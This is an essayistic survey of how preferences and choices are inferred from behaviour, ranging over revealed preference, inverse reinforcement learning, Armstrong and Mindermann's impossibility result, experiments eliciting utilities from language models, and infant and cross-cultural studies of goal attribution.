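The economist knows what Alice passed up only because prices and her budget determine what she could have bought. If the shop had only two tubs of chocolate left in week 1, she could have bought A but not B, and the contradiction would disappear. We therefore can't use revealed preference to work out what her options were, and someone has to settle that beforehand.

An observer also has to decide how to describe the options. In *Objects of revealed preference*, Schwarz imagines someone who takes an apple rather than a banana. She may prefer apples, or she may have wanted to leave the banana for him, or she may like taking whatever is on the left. To avoid prejudging what she cares about, we could describe each option in full detail, down to its being a Monday afternoon in Paris. But then the same option would never come up twice, so no two choices could conflict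 and no pattern could emerge. Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that people care only about quantities of goods. On that assumption Alice was inconsistent, but if she was buying presents and wanted to give mostly the more expensive flavour, she was consistent, because she did that both weeks.

Beliefs also make it harder to infer preferences from choices. The philosopher Daniel Hausman pointed out that someone who prefers apples may still take the banana if she thinks the apple is made of wax. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, accepts that the options must be described consistently with the chooser's beliefs about them. Schwarz doubts that this is enough. A woman might know that one cup holds water and the other petrol, but confuse the two. The descriptions "taking the water" and "taking the petrol" are consistent with her belief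 about which options she has, but if she takes the petrol by mistake, it would be absurd to conclude that she prefers it.

Schwarz suggests describing an option in a way that is true however things turn out, such as "taking the thing that looks like an apple", and then listing what it would lead to in each case. The chooser would get an apple if the fruit is real and a wax apple if it isn't. This works better, but it requires knowing how the fruit looks to her and how likely she thinks each case is. So an economist who infers preferences from choices already relies on some knowledge of the chooser's mind.

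### A summary of choices or a state behind them

Economists often treat a preference as no more than a convenient summary of choices. On this behavioural interpretation, "Alice prefers vanilla" means roughly that she chooses it over the alternatives or would if she had the chance. Most philosophers of decision theory are mentalists, who hold that her preference is a state of mind that helps explain her choice. Hausman, for example, takes a preference to be a comparison of two options that takes into account everything the person considers relevant.

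Franz Dietrich and Christian List defend mentalism in a 2016 paper. They compare preferences to electrons, which physicists infer from observations but don't equate with them. As Thoma describes their position, a state counts as a preference because it plays the role of desire in explaining what people do. List uses the same argument for the reality of options, and the argument likewise implies that Alice's preferences don't depend on observers.

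A summary of people's choices can leave out their reasons, as an example from Amartya Sen shows. Two boys find a large apple and a small one. One of them, invited to choose, takes the large one, and the other complains that he would have taken the small one himself. "Then you have what you wanted," says the first. His reply ignores the difference between taking the small apple out of politeness and wanting it. A boy who dislikes large apples and a boy with good manners could both take the small one, and the records of their choices would be identical.

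In another of Sen's cases, a dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket and has nothing, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. If her preferences are just a summary of her choices, a second apple reverses her preference between one apple and none. A behaviourist can avoid this by treating "taking the last apple" as a separate option. That seems right, but we would separate the options because we know about manners.

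A behaviourist can also reply that one choice is only a small part of the evidence. If each boy eats alone, the polite one will take the large apple and the other will still take the small one. So Sen's example shows that a single choice is ambiguous, but leaves open whether a person's whole pattern of choices is ambiguous too.

Thoma defends the behavioural interpretation without denying that people have desires. The outcomes in decision theory have to be very specific, such as having coffee in the morning when one isn't late and there is enough left for one's flatmate. Few people have attitudes to anything so detailed, and we ordinarily explain their choices by a general desire for coffee. Thoma therefore proposes to treat preferences as a record of choices and to infer general desires from patterns in that record. Decision theory can then also cover habits and impulses, as well as the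 behaviour of rats and pigeons, to which researchers have successfully applied it.

This is a good reason to use the word "preference" for the record of choices, but someone still has to infer the desires from that record. The behavioural interpretation also doesn't make preferences depend on an observer, because Alice would buy the same tubs at the same prices even if no economist ever wrote her purchases down.

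### Computing a reward function

Computer scientists have developed algorithms that infer desires from behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it. One attraction is that a reward function can apply to new situations. If one of the streets Alice takes to the shop is closed, we can predict what she will do much better from knowing that she wants ice cream than from a record of her route.

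Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who published an early algorithm for inferring rewards from behaviour in 2000, noticed that a reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, because every policy is then equally good. In Afriat's theorem, the assumption that more is better rules out the same problem. Ng and Russell instead looked for a reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. That is a sensible rule, but the researchers chose it, and nothing in the behaviour requires it.

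Other ambiguities are easier to handle. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change which actions are best, so we can use either version. If Alice always walks to the shop through the park, she may enjoy the park, or it may be the quickest way. Closing the park or moving the shop would help to show which. In principle, if an agent always acts optimally, watching it in enough different environments settles all such questions.

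People don't always act optimally, so researchers commonly assume that they are noisily rational. The probability of an action is then proportional to exp(βV), where V is the action's value to the person and β measures how reliably they pick the better option. Suppose vanilla is worth 2 to Alice and chocolate is worth 1. If β is 1, the probability that she picks vanilla is e² / (e² + e¹), or about 73%. If β is 3, it rises to about 95%, and if β is 0, she chooses at random. Psychologists use similar rules to model how people interpret one another.

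An observer can also run the calculation backwards, from Alice's choices to her preferences. She has ordered vanilla on 73 of 100 visits. If β is 1, vanilla is worth about 1 point more to her than chocolate, and if β is 2, about half a point more. If β is −1, vanilla is worth about 1 point less, and she tends to pick the flavour she likes less. The observer can estimate only β multiplied by the difference in value from these orders. Researchers rule out negative β because they assume that people are at least trying to get what they want.

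The rule also goes wrong when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a man wants to give up ice cream but passes the shop on his way home and buys some thirty evenings running. If buying is worth 1 less to him than walking past, and β is 1, he should buy on about 27% of evenings. The chance of his buying on all thirty would be less than one in 10¹⁷, so the program will infer that he prefers to buy it. Owain Evans and colleagues wrote programs that infer people's preferences together with specific biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate pleasures. These programs can give a better account of the man, but only because somebody specified which biases to look for.

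### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an observer cannot learn people's weaknesses as well as their preferences from behaviour alone, though this would be better than relying on such a list. They describe a person by a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into actions and so includes all of her biases. The observer sees only the resulting policy. To make the problem as easy as possible, they assume that the observer already knows the whole policy and can predict her perfectly in every situation, so further watching would add nothing.

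Take the part of Alice's policy that covers a counter with both flavours, where she always orders vanilla.

| Planner | Value of vanilla | Value of chocolate | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | vanilla |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | vanilla |
| Indifferent: orders vanilla whatever the rewards are | anything | anything | vanilla |

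The same construction works for a whole policy. For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the policy, so every reward function is compatible with the policy. The anti-rational version works because reversing both the rewards and the planner leaves the policy unchanged. Asking Alice doesn't help, since her answers are part of her policy. If she says she loves vanilla, the anti-rational interpretation is that she says so because she hates saying it.

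An assistant that tries to give Alice what she wants could then fail badly. Whatever it does, some reward function consistent with her behaviour makes the result at least half as bad as the worst outcome possible under any reward function.

Many theories often fit the same data, and scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them.

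1. Any planner and reward function that fit Alice can be turned into her policy by running the planner on the rewards, which takes only a short extra program. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Her policy can be turned into an absurd pair just as easily. One such pair is the indifferent planner with zero reward. Another is a planner that takes whatever action has the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for anything else. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.

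Suppose Alice's policy takes a million bits to write down and each conversion takes 1,000. Then every pair that fits needs at least 999,000 bits, and the absurd ones need at most about 1,001,000. A sensible account of Alice might say that she loves ice cream but orders a third scoop because she underestimates how full she will feel. If specifying which of her actions are mistakes like this, and how large the mistakes are, takes 50,000 extra bits, then the absurd pairs are simpler. Even if it takes no extra bits, the sensible account has no clear advantage over them. The sensible account is also about as simple as its reverse, in which she hates everything she seems to love.

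Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove how large that extra complexity is, but they offer a conjecture and several reasons for it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human bias would have to include the sizes of many such effects. People also disagree about what counts as rational, both between cultures and within them, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. Finally, thousands of years of work on human rationality have not produced a simple method for telling preferences from mistakes. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that our judgements about rationality are complex, but those judgements may only approximate a simpler truth.

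Simplicity is also a less reliable standard than the example suggests. Program length is usually turned into probability by halving the probability for each extra bit, so a theory whose program is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times more likely. The sensible pair might be shorter by that much, but differences this small depend on the programming language, just as the length of Dennett's descriptions does. One language might have a short command for "take the highest" and another for "take the lowest", and nobody has a convincing way to pick the language.

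### What extra assumptions can do

A behaviourist can ignore the theorem. If "Alice prefers vanilla" just means that she chooses it, then the anti-rational interpretation contradicts itself. But on this definition, nobody can choose against their own preferences. The man who buys ice cream every evening prefers to buy it and has no bad habit to give up. Anyone who thinks he is making a mistake needs a way to separate what he wants from how he acts on it, and the theorem shows that behaviour doesn't provide one.

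Mentalists also have a reply to the anti-rational interpretation. On a view like Lewis's, a state counts as a desire because of what it typically does, and desires typically lead people to pursue what they want. A "hatred" of vanilla that made Alice seek vanilla out, praise it and sulk when it ran out would be a liking. But this reply helps much less with the third scoop. Liking ice cream and misjudging one's appetite are both ordinary, so we can't tell from the meaning of "desire" whether Alice wanted the scoop or made a mistake.

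A policy describes only what Alice does, so researchers could get more evidence by examining her brain. The indifferent planner would look less plausible if something in her brain compared the flavours, and more plausible if nothing did. Lewis's knower has this evidence but Armstrong and Mindermann's observer does not, so the theorem doesn't show that there is no fact about what Alice wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann call for "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to value and what counts as roughly rational. Assuming that Alice is noisily rational with a positive β determines her preferences up to scale, but the same assumption would lead us to misread the man who gives in every evening. A more flexible program could start from noisy rationality and adjust its model of the planner to fit Alice's behaviour. Researchers could also learn how she errs by studying her in tasks where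 they already know what she wants, such as a chess game she is paid to win. They could then use that knowledge to interpret her other choices, such as those about ice cream, provided she makes the same sort of errors there.

People must already be making assumptions of this kind, since they constantly judge what others want and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. This agreement makes conversation possible, but the assumptions could still be false. If they roughly describe how Alice's mind works, they help observers find a preference she already had. If they are only a habit that observers share, part of what observers call her preference comes from the observers themselves.

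### Asking language models to choose

Large language models suit this kind of inference because researchers can ask them the same question thousands of times without earlier answers affecting later ones. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. The researchers asked which outcome each model preferred and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer.

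The researchers then fitted a utility function with some randomness, giving each outcome an average utility and a spread. The larger the gap between two averages relative to their spreads, the more reliably the model should pick the outcome with the higher average. The function fit larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, where a model picks X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Choosing at random would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. The largest models also gave their highest-utility answer to more than 60% of open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire.

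Consistency alone is weak evidence of values. A program that always picked whichever description came first in the alphabet would never produce a cycle, but its rankings would change if the descriptions were translated. Mazeika and colleagues have better evidence, because the two models they checked gave much the same rankings when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors or relabelled the options.

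Their method still needs an assumption about how the models turn preferences into answers. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. It always took the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret "always A" as the model's way of expressing indifference, so they average its answers across the two orders, which gives 50–50. In support, they show that the utility function predicts other choices better with this averaging.

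*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) is stricter about such answers, treating a model's probabilities as stable preferences only if the labels on the options make no difference. "Always A" fails that condition. It could also come from a bias towards the letter A that is strong enough to hide a slight preference for the car. Averaging is a reasonable way to remove the bias, but it requires the researchers to decide which part of the behaviour is error, as Armstrong and Mindermann said someone must.

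In the most widely noticed result, Mazeika and colleagues calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared the same countries using rating scales. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale that forced it to lean one way, but it chose "no preference" for every pair when a five-point scale offered that as the middle option.

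Khan and colleagues conclude that the model's answers are largely a product of how researchers ask. Their other experiments support this more directly. They changed the format of survey questions without changing the meaning, either by reversing the order of the possible answers or by asking for a number instead of words. Across five leading models, these changes often shifted the answers by more than countries typically differ in human surveys.

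The "no preference" result is different because it comes from adding an option to the menu. Someone who picks Japan over the United States when she has to choose, and picks "no preference" when she can, hasn't contradicted herself. She may be nearly indifferent, with a slight leaning that shows only when she is forced to choose. Or she may think that ranking lives is improper and avoid it whenever possible, like Sen's polite boy with the apples. GPT-4o's answers fit both descriptions. But they count against the more dramatic claim that it would readily sacrifice ten Americans for one Japanese person, because the question that produced that figure left out the option GPT-4o always chose when it was available.

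Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) later tested whether one ranking is enough to predict a model's choices. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, they asked seven open-weight models to compare every pair in sets of 50 jokes, cities, isotopes and people in moral dilemmas. Their test was stricter than counting cycles. Suppose a model has one ranking and its judgements of every item are equally noisy. If it picks X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 60% of the time, it should pick X over Z at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even when the researchers kept the wording and order fixed.

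Mazeika and colleagues allow some outcomes to be noisier than others, and a single ranking with uneven noise can also break the rule. But such a ranking can't make the majority choices form a cycle, and Chawla and colleagues found cycles of this kind. One OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, would usually sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

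Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model may draw on several rankings, each of them consistent. Suppose it uses three equally often: X–Y–Z, Y–Z–X and Z–X–Y. It will then pick X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, each two times out of three. Voting theorists have known for centuries that a group's majority preferences can form this kind of cycle. In most cases, a mixture of rankings predicted new choices at least as well as a single ranking. But some models needed several rankings even for questions of fact. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver third among 50 US cities by population in some of its rankings and 41st in another. This looks like confusion, so finding several rankings doesn't show that the model has conflicting values.

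Even a single consistent ranking may have little to do with what a model does elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utility functions to seven recent models and predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then gave each model writing tasks, such as essays and grant proposals, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. The model had ranked some of these outcomes highly and others near the bottom. Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

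| Comparison | How often judges preferred the work named first |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when a prompt urged them to, so they weren't already doing their best. They may not have believed in the sponsor, but that can't be the whole explanation, because promising something harmful made their work worse. They may still have been reacting to harmful words, which developers train models to avoid, without expecting their essays to have any consequences. Zhou and Ackerman also left out the most advanced models because of the cost.

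If a person said she would rather save a thousand lives than ten, and then worked no harder for the thousand, we would look for an explanation, such as doubt or tiredness, before concluding that she didn't care. We can do this because we have a detailed theory of how people's desires affect their work. Nobody has such a theory for language models yet, so it is unclear whether the writing tasks failed to bring out a preference or the forced choices created the appearance of one.

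## How people read choices from behaviour

Infants interpret other people's behaviour in terms of goals before they can talk, and people also attribute goals to things that have no mind. If viewers see choices in pieces of cardboard, or disagree about whether a man in a video is choosing, choices may seem to exist only in the minds of observers.

### A triangle that picks fights

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. The shapes were cardboard cut-outs, which the researchers shifted slightly between exposures.

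Thirty-four women wrote down what happened in the film. Only one described it almost entirely in geometric terms, and even she once called the large triangle "he". The others all described the shapes as living things, mostly people, though two of them saw birds. Another 36 women were told to treat the shapes as people, and they largely agreed about what kind of people they were. All but one described the large triangle as aggressive, a bully or something similar. Asked why the disc went into the house, 33 said that it was hiding or looking for protection. Half of the group thought that two men were fighting over a woman.

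The viewers were wrong if they took the shapes to have minds, since pieces of cardboard don't want anything. But they weren't simply making things up. Heider and Simmel also wrote that one shape "chases" another, because a purely geometrical description would be "too complicated and too difficult to understand". Dennett would call the chase a real pattern, since describing it takes far fewer words than listing the shapes' positions. Here the pattern came from the two people moving the cardboard.

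A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two described human actions, though this is weak evidence because the questions asked what kind of person each shape was. Their stories varied much more. One woman saw a man struggling with Fate, another saw an attempt to kill a prisoner, and another saw a couple arguing over their child. Viewers can evidently find people in almost any lively movement, but how much they agree about what those people are doing depends on the movement.

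People also over-attribute intention to each other. In 2008 the psychologist Evelyn Rosset gave adults short descriptions of acts that are usually accidents and asked whether each was deliberate. Those who had to answer quickly judged more of the acts deliberate than those who had more time. People may therefore assume intention at first, then drop that assumption when they have time to think of another explanation.

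According to research that Phillips (2002) describes, toddlers and preschoolers distinguish voluntary actions from unintended movements such as shaking. If a man's seizure knocked a cone to the floor, they would probably not think he chose to do it. Beier and Carey (2013) report that infants under two can tell agents from inanimate objects, partly by whether a thing responds to what others do.

### What a one-year-old expects

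Infants look less at an event as it repeats, and they tend to look longer when something surprises them. Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, used this to test what one-year-olds expect of an agent. The infants watched an animated shape go over an obstacle to reach its goal until they lost interest. Then the obstacle disappeared. The infants looked longer when the shape repeated its detour than when it went straight to the goal.

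The infants had already seen the detour many times, so if they had only been reacting to a new movement, they would have looked longer at the straight path. Gergely and colleagues conclude that the infants had identified the shape's goal and could judge whether its way of reaching the goal was rational.

It is less clear whether the infants thought of the shape as *wanting* anything. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) gives two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only a result, while "It wanted to be on the other side" mentions a mental state. The paper argues that infants start with the first kind of explanation and later extend it into the second. If so, a one-year-old can predict which path an agent will take without any idea that the agent selects it. Predicting an action from a goal would then be a separate ability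 from attributing a choice, and would develop earlier.

### Five toys from a box

An observer can learn little about what someone likes from a single choice, but more from a series of choices that is unlikely to happen by chance. In *Young children use statistical sampling to infer the preferences of others*, Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010) tested whether children understand this. Three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet look into a box and take out five red discs. For some children the box held only red discs, and for others it also held blue flowers. The experimenter then put out a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder, and asked the child to pick the one Squirrel liked. Each child did this twice, with different toys.

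*The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) reports how many times out of two, on average, children picked the kind of toy Squirrel had taken. The middle column shows the chance that someone drawing blindly from a large box would get five of that kind.

| Share of the box | Chance of drawing five in a row | Times children picked that toy (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | about 1 in 5,300 | 1.67 |
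| 50% | 1 in 32 | 1.29 |
| 100% | certain | 0.96 |

A child guessing at random among three toys would score 0.67. Squirrel did the same thing in every version, so the children must have considered what he left in the box.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others* describes a study in which children of 18 to 24 months watched an adult take five toys of one kind from a box and play with them happily. The children inferred that the adult preferred those toys when they made up 18% of the box, but not when they made up 82%.

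The statistics show only that Squirrel wasn't drawing at random. He could have been removing the discs because he hated them, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour can't rule out that kind of interpretation. The children assumed he took the discs because he liked them.

Lucas and colleagues reproduced the children's answers with a model that economists use for consumers, in which people are more likely to pick what they value more. The model failed in one case. When the box held only discs, an observer should learn nothing about Squirrel's preferences from seeing Squirrel take discs, yet the children picked the disc somewhat more often than they would have by guessing. The difference was small enough to be chance, but the model fitted better once Lucas and colleagues added an unseen option, such as leaving the toys alone. Perhaps the children thought that Squirrel could have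 walked away, in which case taking five discs was evidence of a preference for them. Observers, like economists, draw conclusions about preferences that depend on what they think the options were.

Younger children can draw a different conclusion from the same behaviour. In an experiment by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik, which Lucas and colleagues also model, an adult tasted raw broccoli with pleasure and crackers with disgust, then held out her hand and asked for some. Most of the children themselves preferred crackers. About 12% of the 14-month-olds' offers were broccoli, compared with 69% of the 18-month-olds'. Lucas and colleagues suggest that the younger children were being reasonable. If a child has mostly seen people who like what she likes, "everyone likes the same things" is a simple theory that fits her evidence, and she needs more observations before that evidence justifies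 a more complex theory in which each person has separate tastes.

The older children thought the adult wanted broccoli, while the younger ones thought she wanted crackers. The older children were better at working out which food the experimenters had decided she would appear to like, so the disagreement doesn't mean that what she wanted depended on who was observing her.

### Running a plan backwards

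Infants and preschoolers both seem to ask which goal would make an action sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, turned this into a calculation. Planning goes from a goal to a route, so an observer who sees the route can work backwards:

P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The first factor on the right measures how well each goal predicts the path, and the second is how likely the goal was before the agent moved. Baker and colleagues calculate the first factor by giving each step a penalty proportional to its length and using the noisy-rational rule to turn penalties into probabilities.

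Suppose Alice is crossing a square towards two ice-cream kiosks, one selling only vanilla and the other only chocolate. A wall with a gate stands in her way. Going through the gate is 3 units shorter if she is heading for the chocolate, but going round the wall is 2 units shorter if she is heading for the vanilla. Bob knows that three quarters of the people who cross the square want chocolate. He sees Alice go round the wall. With β at 1, his calculation looks like this.

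| Goal | Probability beforehand | Probability of going round, given the goal | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.220 | 86% |
| Chocolate | 0.75 | 0.047 | 0.036 | 14% |

Each figure in the last column is that row's product divided by the sum of the two products. If the wall had no gate, Alice would have to go round it for either flavour. Bob would see her take the same path, but he would be left with his original 25% and 75%, because she would have had no other route to reject.

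Baker and colleagues compared calculations of this kind with people's judgements. Volunteers watched circles move through a grid with a wall and three marked goals, and were told to think of the circles as intelligent aliens. In the first experiment, 16 people rated how likely each goal was when the alien paused partway. In the second, another 16 saw the whole path and rated how likely the alien was to have had each goal in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw an alien's previous routes and predicted which way it would go from a new starting place. The table gives the correlation between people's judgements and each of four models, with 1 being a perfect match.

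| What the model assumes | Goal so far | Goal at an earlier point | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A final goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| The goal is whatever the last step headed towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The last model is a simple rule of thumb that ignores most of the path, and in the first experiment it did almost as well as the best planning model. Their predictions differed when the latest steps pointed equally towards two goals. The rule of thumb gives the two goals about the same probability in that case. But if the circle had gone round the wall when it could have used a gap, people thought the upper goal nearly twice as likely as the lower one, because an alien heading for the lower goal would have gone through the gap.

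No single assumption about goals fitted all three tasks. Baker and colleagues also adjusted each model's settings to fit the ratings, although they used a statistical check against overfitting. There were few volunteers, and the cover story told them that the circles were agents. The results are therefore good evidence about how people infer a goal once they have taken the intentional stance, but they provide little evidence about what leads people to take it.

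### What the effort shows

Bob can also estimate how much Alice values a goal from the effort she puts into reaching it. Suppose Alice could have bought chocolate two minutes away but walks fifteen minutes for vanilla. If she weighs reward against effort, vanilla must be worth at least thirteen more minutes of walking to her than chocolate. If she stops at the nearer kiosk, Bob learns much less, because she may prefer chocolate or may prefer vanilla by up to thirteen minutes of walking.

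By the age of five, children explain people's actions by assuming that people plan to get the most reward for the least effort, according to work by Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues cited in Liu and Spelke (2016). In 2017, Shari Liu and colleagues reported a simpler version of this reasoning in ten-month-olds. The infants watched a cartoon character that was willing to tackle a bigger obstacle to reach one target than the other. When the character could then reach either target just as easily, the infants looked longer if it went to the one it had made less effort to reach. They seemed to expect it to go to the target it had worked harder for.

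This doesn't have to mean that infants calculate utilities, since they might have only a rough rule that agents return to things they have struggled for. Liu (2021) leaves open whether infants have a coherent theory that combines what people want, see and can make happen.

An observer who infers value from effort can also go wrong by misjudging the effort. If Alice enjoys the walk and Bob doesn't realise it, he will overestimate how much she likes vanilla.

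### The same actions, counted differently

These experiments mostly concern which goal an agent has or what it prefers. Krishna Savani and colleagues asked the more basic question of whether people count an act as a choice at all. In *The Paradoxical Consequences of Choice*, Madan and Savani (2020) describe a traveller who gets lunch, boards with priority, puts away a phone and accepts a drink, and they ask whether the trip involved 5, 72 or 103 choices. People who had done the same things would probably give different numbers.

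Some of the differences are cultural. *What Counts as a Choice?* (2010) describes five studies in which Americans were more likely than Indians to see their own and other people's behaviour as choices. Savani's dissertation, *Cultural variation in choice and its consequences* (2010), describes each study separately, and their results vary.

In the first study, Americans reported making more choices in a day than Indians did. Their days may simply have contained more choices, so this study can't show whether the difference lay in the observers or in what they observed. In two others, an experimenter subtly led everyone through the same series of actions, and again Americans were more likely to say they had been choosing. Holding the actions constant helps, but two people who both pick up a blue pen may have thought differently. One might have compared the pens while the other took the nearest.

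The clearest comparison uses a video of an actor spending time in his apartment. Americans counted more choices in it than the other viewers did. Since everyone watched the same video, the difference has to come from the viewers.

Other results suggest that the groups differ in more than how freely they use the word "choice". The gap widened for important real-life decisions, which Americans were more likely to call choices and Indians less likely. Indians were also more likely to see a choice when an action responded to another person, which made no difference for Americans. Neither pattern is easy to explain if Indians simply apply a stricter standard to everything.

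An observer's attributions can also change within minutes. Savani and colleagues use several methods to induce a "choice mindset", a tendency to interpret behaviour as a matter of choice. In one, some participants press a button whenever the actor in a video makes a choice, while others press it whenever he touches an object. In another, some participants list the choices they made yesterday, while others list things they did.

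In studies that Madan and Savani review, people in a choice mindset were more likely to blame victims for their misfortunes. After recalling their own choices, people were less disturbed by the pay gap between chief executives and average workers. Negotiators who had recalled choices were more likely to think that the other side still had a choice even after it claimed to have reached its limit, and they bargained for longer and got better deals. The effects may depend on culture. The Association for Psychological Science's *What Choice Do We Have?* reports an experiment in which students picked among things like pens and chocolate bars, then read about a poor child. Thinking about choice made the Americans less empathetic but had no effect on the Indians.

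Much of this research comes from Savani and his collaborators, and Madan and Savani say that few studies have directly compared the mindset across cultures. Still, if the findings hold up, they should worry anyone who has to judge others. Pressing a button during a video doesn't change how the victim became ill or unemployed, and a juror who blames a defendant more after a morning of shopping has learned nothing new about what the defendant did.

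In the talk abstract *Does Choice Lie in the Eyes of the Beholder?*, Savani proposes that people in the same objective circumstances can see either a series of actions or a series of choices. The evidence supports this as a claim about what people *see*. To support a claim about choices themselves, one would need to rule out two other explanations of the video result. One group of viewers might be more accurate than the other. Or the groups might mean different things by "choice", as Britons and Americans do by "chips". In that case, each group could be right in its own sense of the word, and the actor's movements would determine both answers.

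### Whether the alternative has to be real

English speakers seem to mean more than one thing by "choice". Shepard and O'Grady used the story of the cancelled camping trip to show that people distinguish making a choice from having one. Philosophers who think determinism would remove choice are usually thinking of *genuinely* open alternatives, which the person really could have taken. An alternative is *psychologically* open as long as the person can consider it.

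When Shepard and O'Grady asked people to define "having a choice", 81% of the definitions mentioned alternatives, 55% mentioned an ability and 28% mentioned freedom. Ability and freedom were both rare in definitions of "making a choice". Researchers who ask only whether people believe in choice may therefore get a mix of answers about having a choice and answers about making one.

One possible flaw in the camping experiment was timing. Participants might have judged whether Stephanie *made* a choice at the moment she said yes, but whether she *had* one later, after she learned that the organisers had cancelled. Shepard and O'Grady repeated the experiment with 30 new participants and asked about the moment she agreed. The cancellation again lowered the ratings for having a choice but not for making one.

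Shepard and O'Grady describe John Turri's finding that outcomes also affect people's judgements about choice. When an outcome was bad or neutral, these judgements depended on whether the alternatives were genuinely open, but when it was good, they didn't. It is hard to see how a good outcome could change which alternatives were open beforehand. Perhaps people want to give credit for good results and look less carefully at whether the person could have avoided them. This could be a bias in the observer, or it could be part of the ordinary concept of choice, which would then already include some praise and blame.

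People's concept of choice, whichever one they use, may not apply to anything in the world. If having a choice requires genuinely open alternatives and the universe has none, then everyone who thinks they have a choice is wrong.

### Checking against a known goal

Observers' attributions vary, which shows that they depend on the observer, but what is being judged may not. People also differ in their guesses about the height of a tree, which is the same whoever is guessing. If observers regularly identified a goal that somebody had set in advance without telling them, it would be hard to argue that they were inventing it.

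Few of the experiments above can test this. Heider and Simmel say they were not trying to find out whether responses were correct. Baker and colleagues report correlations between a model's judgements and people's, and both could be wrong in the same way. But in their first two experiments, they generated each path by picking a goal and then, if the wall had a gap, a route around the wall or through the gap, so each path has a right answer of a sort.

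By that standard, people did well when the circle took an efficient route. They were unsure early on and became confident once the path clearly favoured one goal. They did worse when the route was inefficient for its goal, such as going round the wall to reach the lower goal, because they first favoured another goal and then switched. In the second experiment, even people who had seen the complete path often gave different ratings for different points along it, as though the alien had changed its mind, although the procedure that generated the path had only one goal throughout. The mistake was sensible, since a real traveller who took that route might have changed plans, but it shows that people using this method can see a change of mind that didn't happen when behaviour is inefficient.

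A better test uses movements that real people make in pursuit of a goal. Clark Barrett, Peter Todd and colleagues published one in 2005 in *Accurate judgments of intention from motion cues alone*. Players controlled simple figures on a computer screen and were told to chase, follow or court another figure, for example. Other people watched only the movements and tried to identify what was going on. The viewers included adults in Germany and Shuar adults, who live by hunting and gardening in the Ecuadorian Amazon. Both groups did considerably better than chance.

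The Shuar viewers had grown up in a society very different from the players', and none of the viewers had heard the instructions. The simplest explanation of their success is that players move differently when they are trying to chase than when they are trying to court, and that people in both places can detect the difference. The instruction helped to produce the movements, which a viewer's later interpretation could not have done, so it is not just another interpretation.

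An observer can correctly identify someone's goal and still be wrong about their preferences. Savani, Markus and Conner (2008), in *Let your preference be your guide*, report that Indians' choices are less closely tied to their personal preferences than North Americans' are. An observer who assumes that everyone picks what they like best will therefore misread an Indian customer's order more often than an American's. Children may begin with a similar assumption. In *When Choices Are Not Personal*, by Diesendruck, Salzer and colleagues, preschoolers who saw one person select toys took the selection to show only that person's taste.

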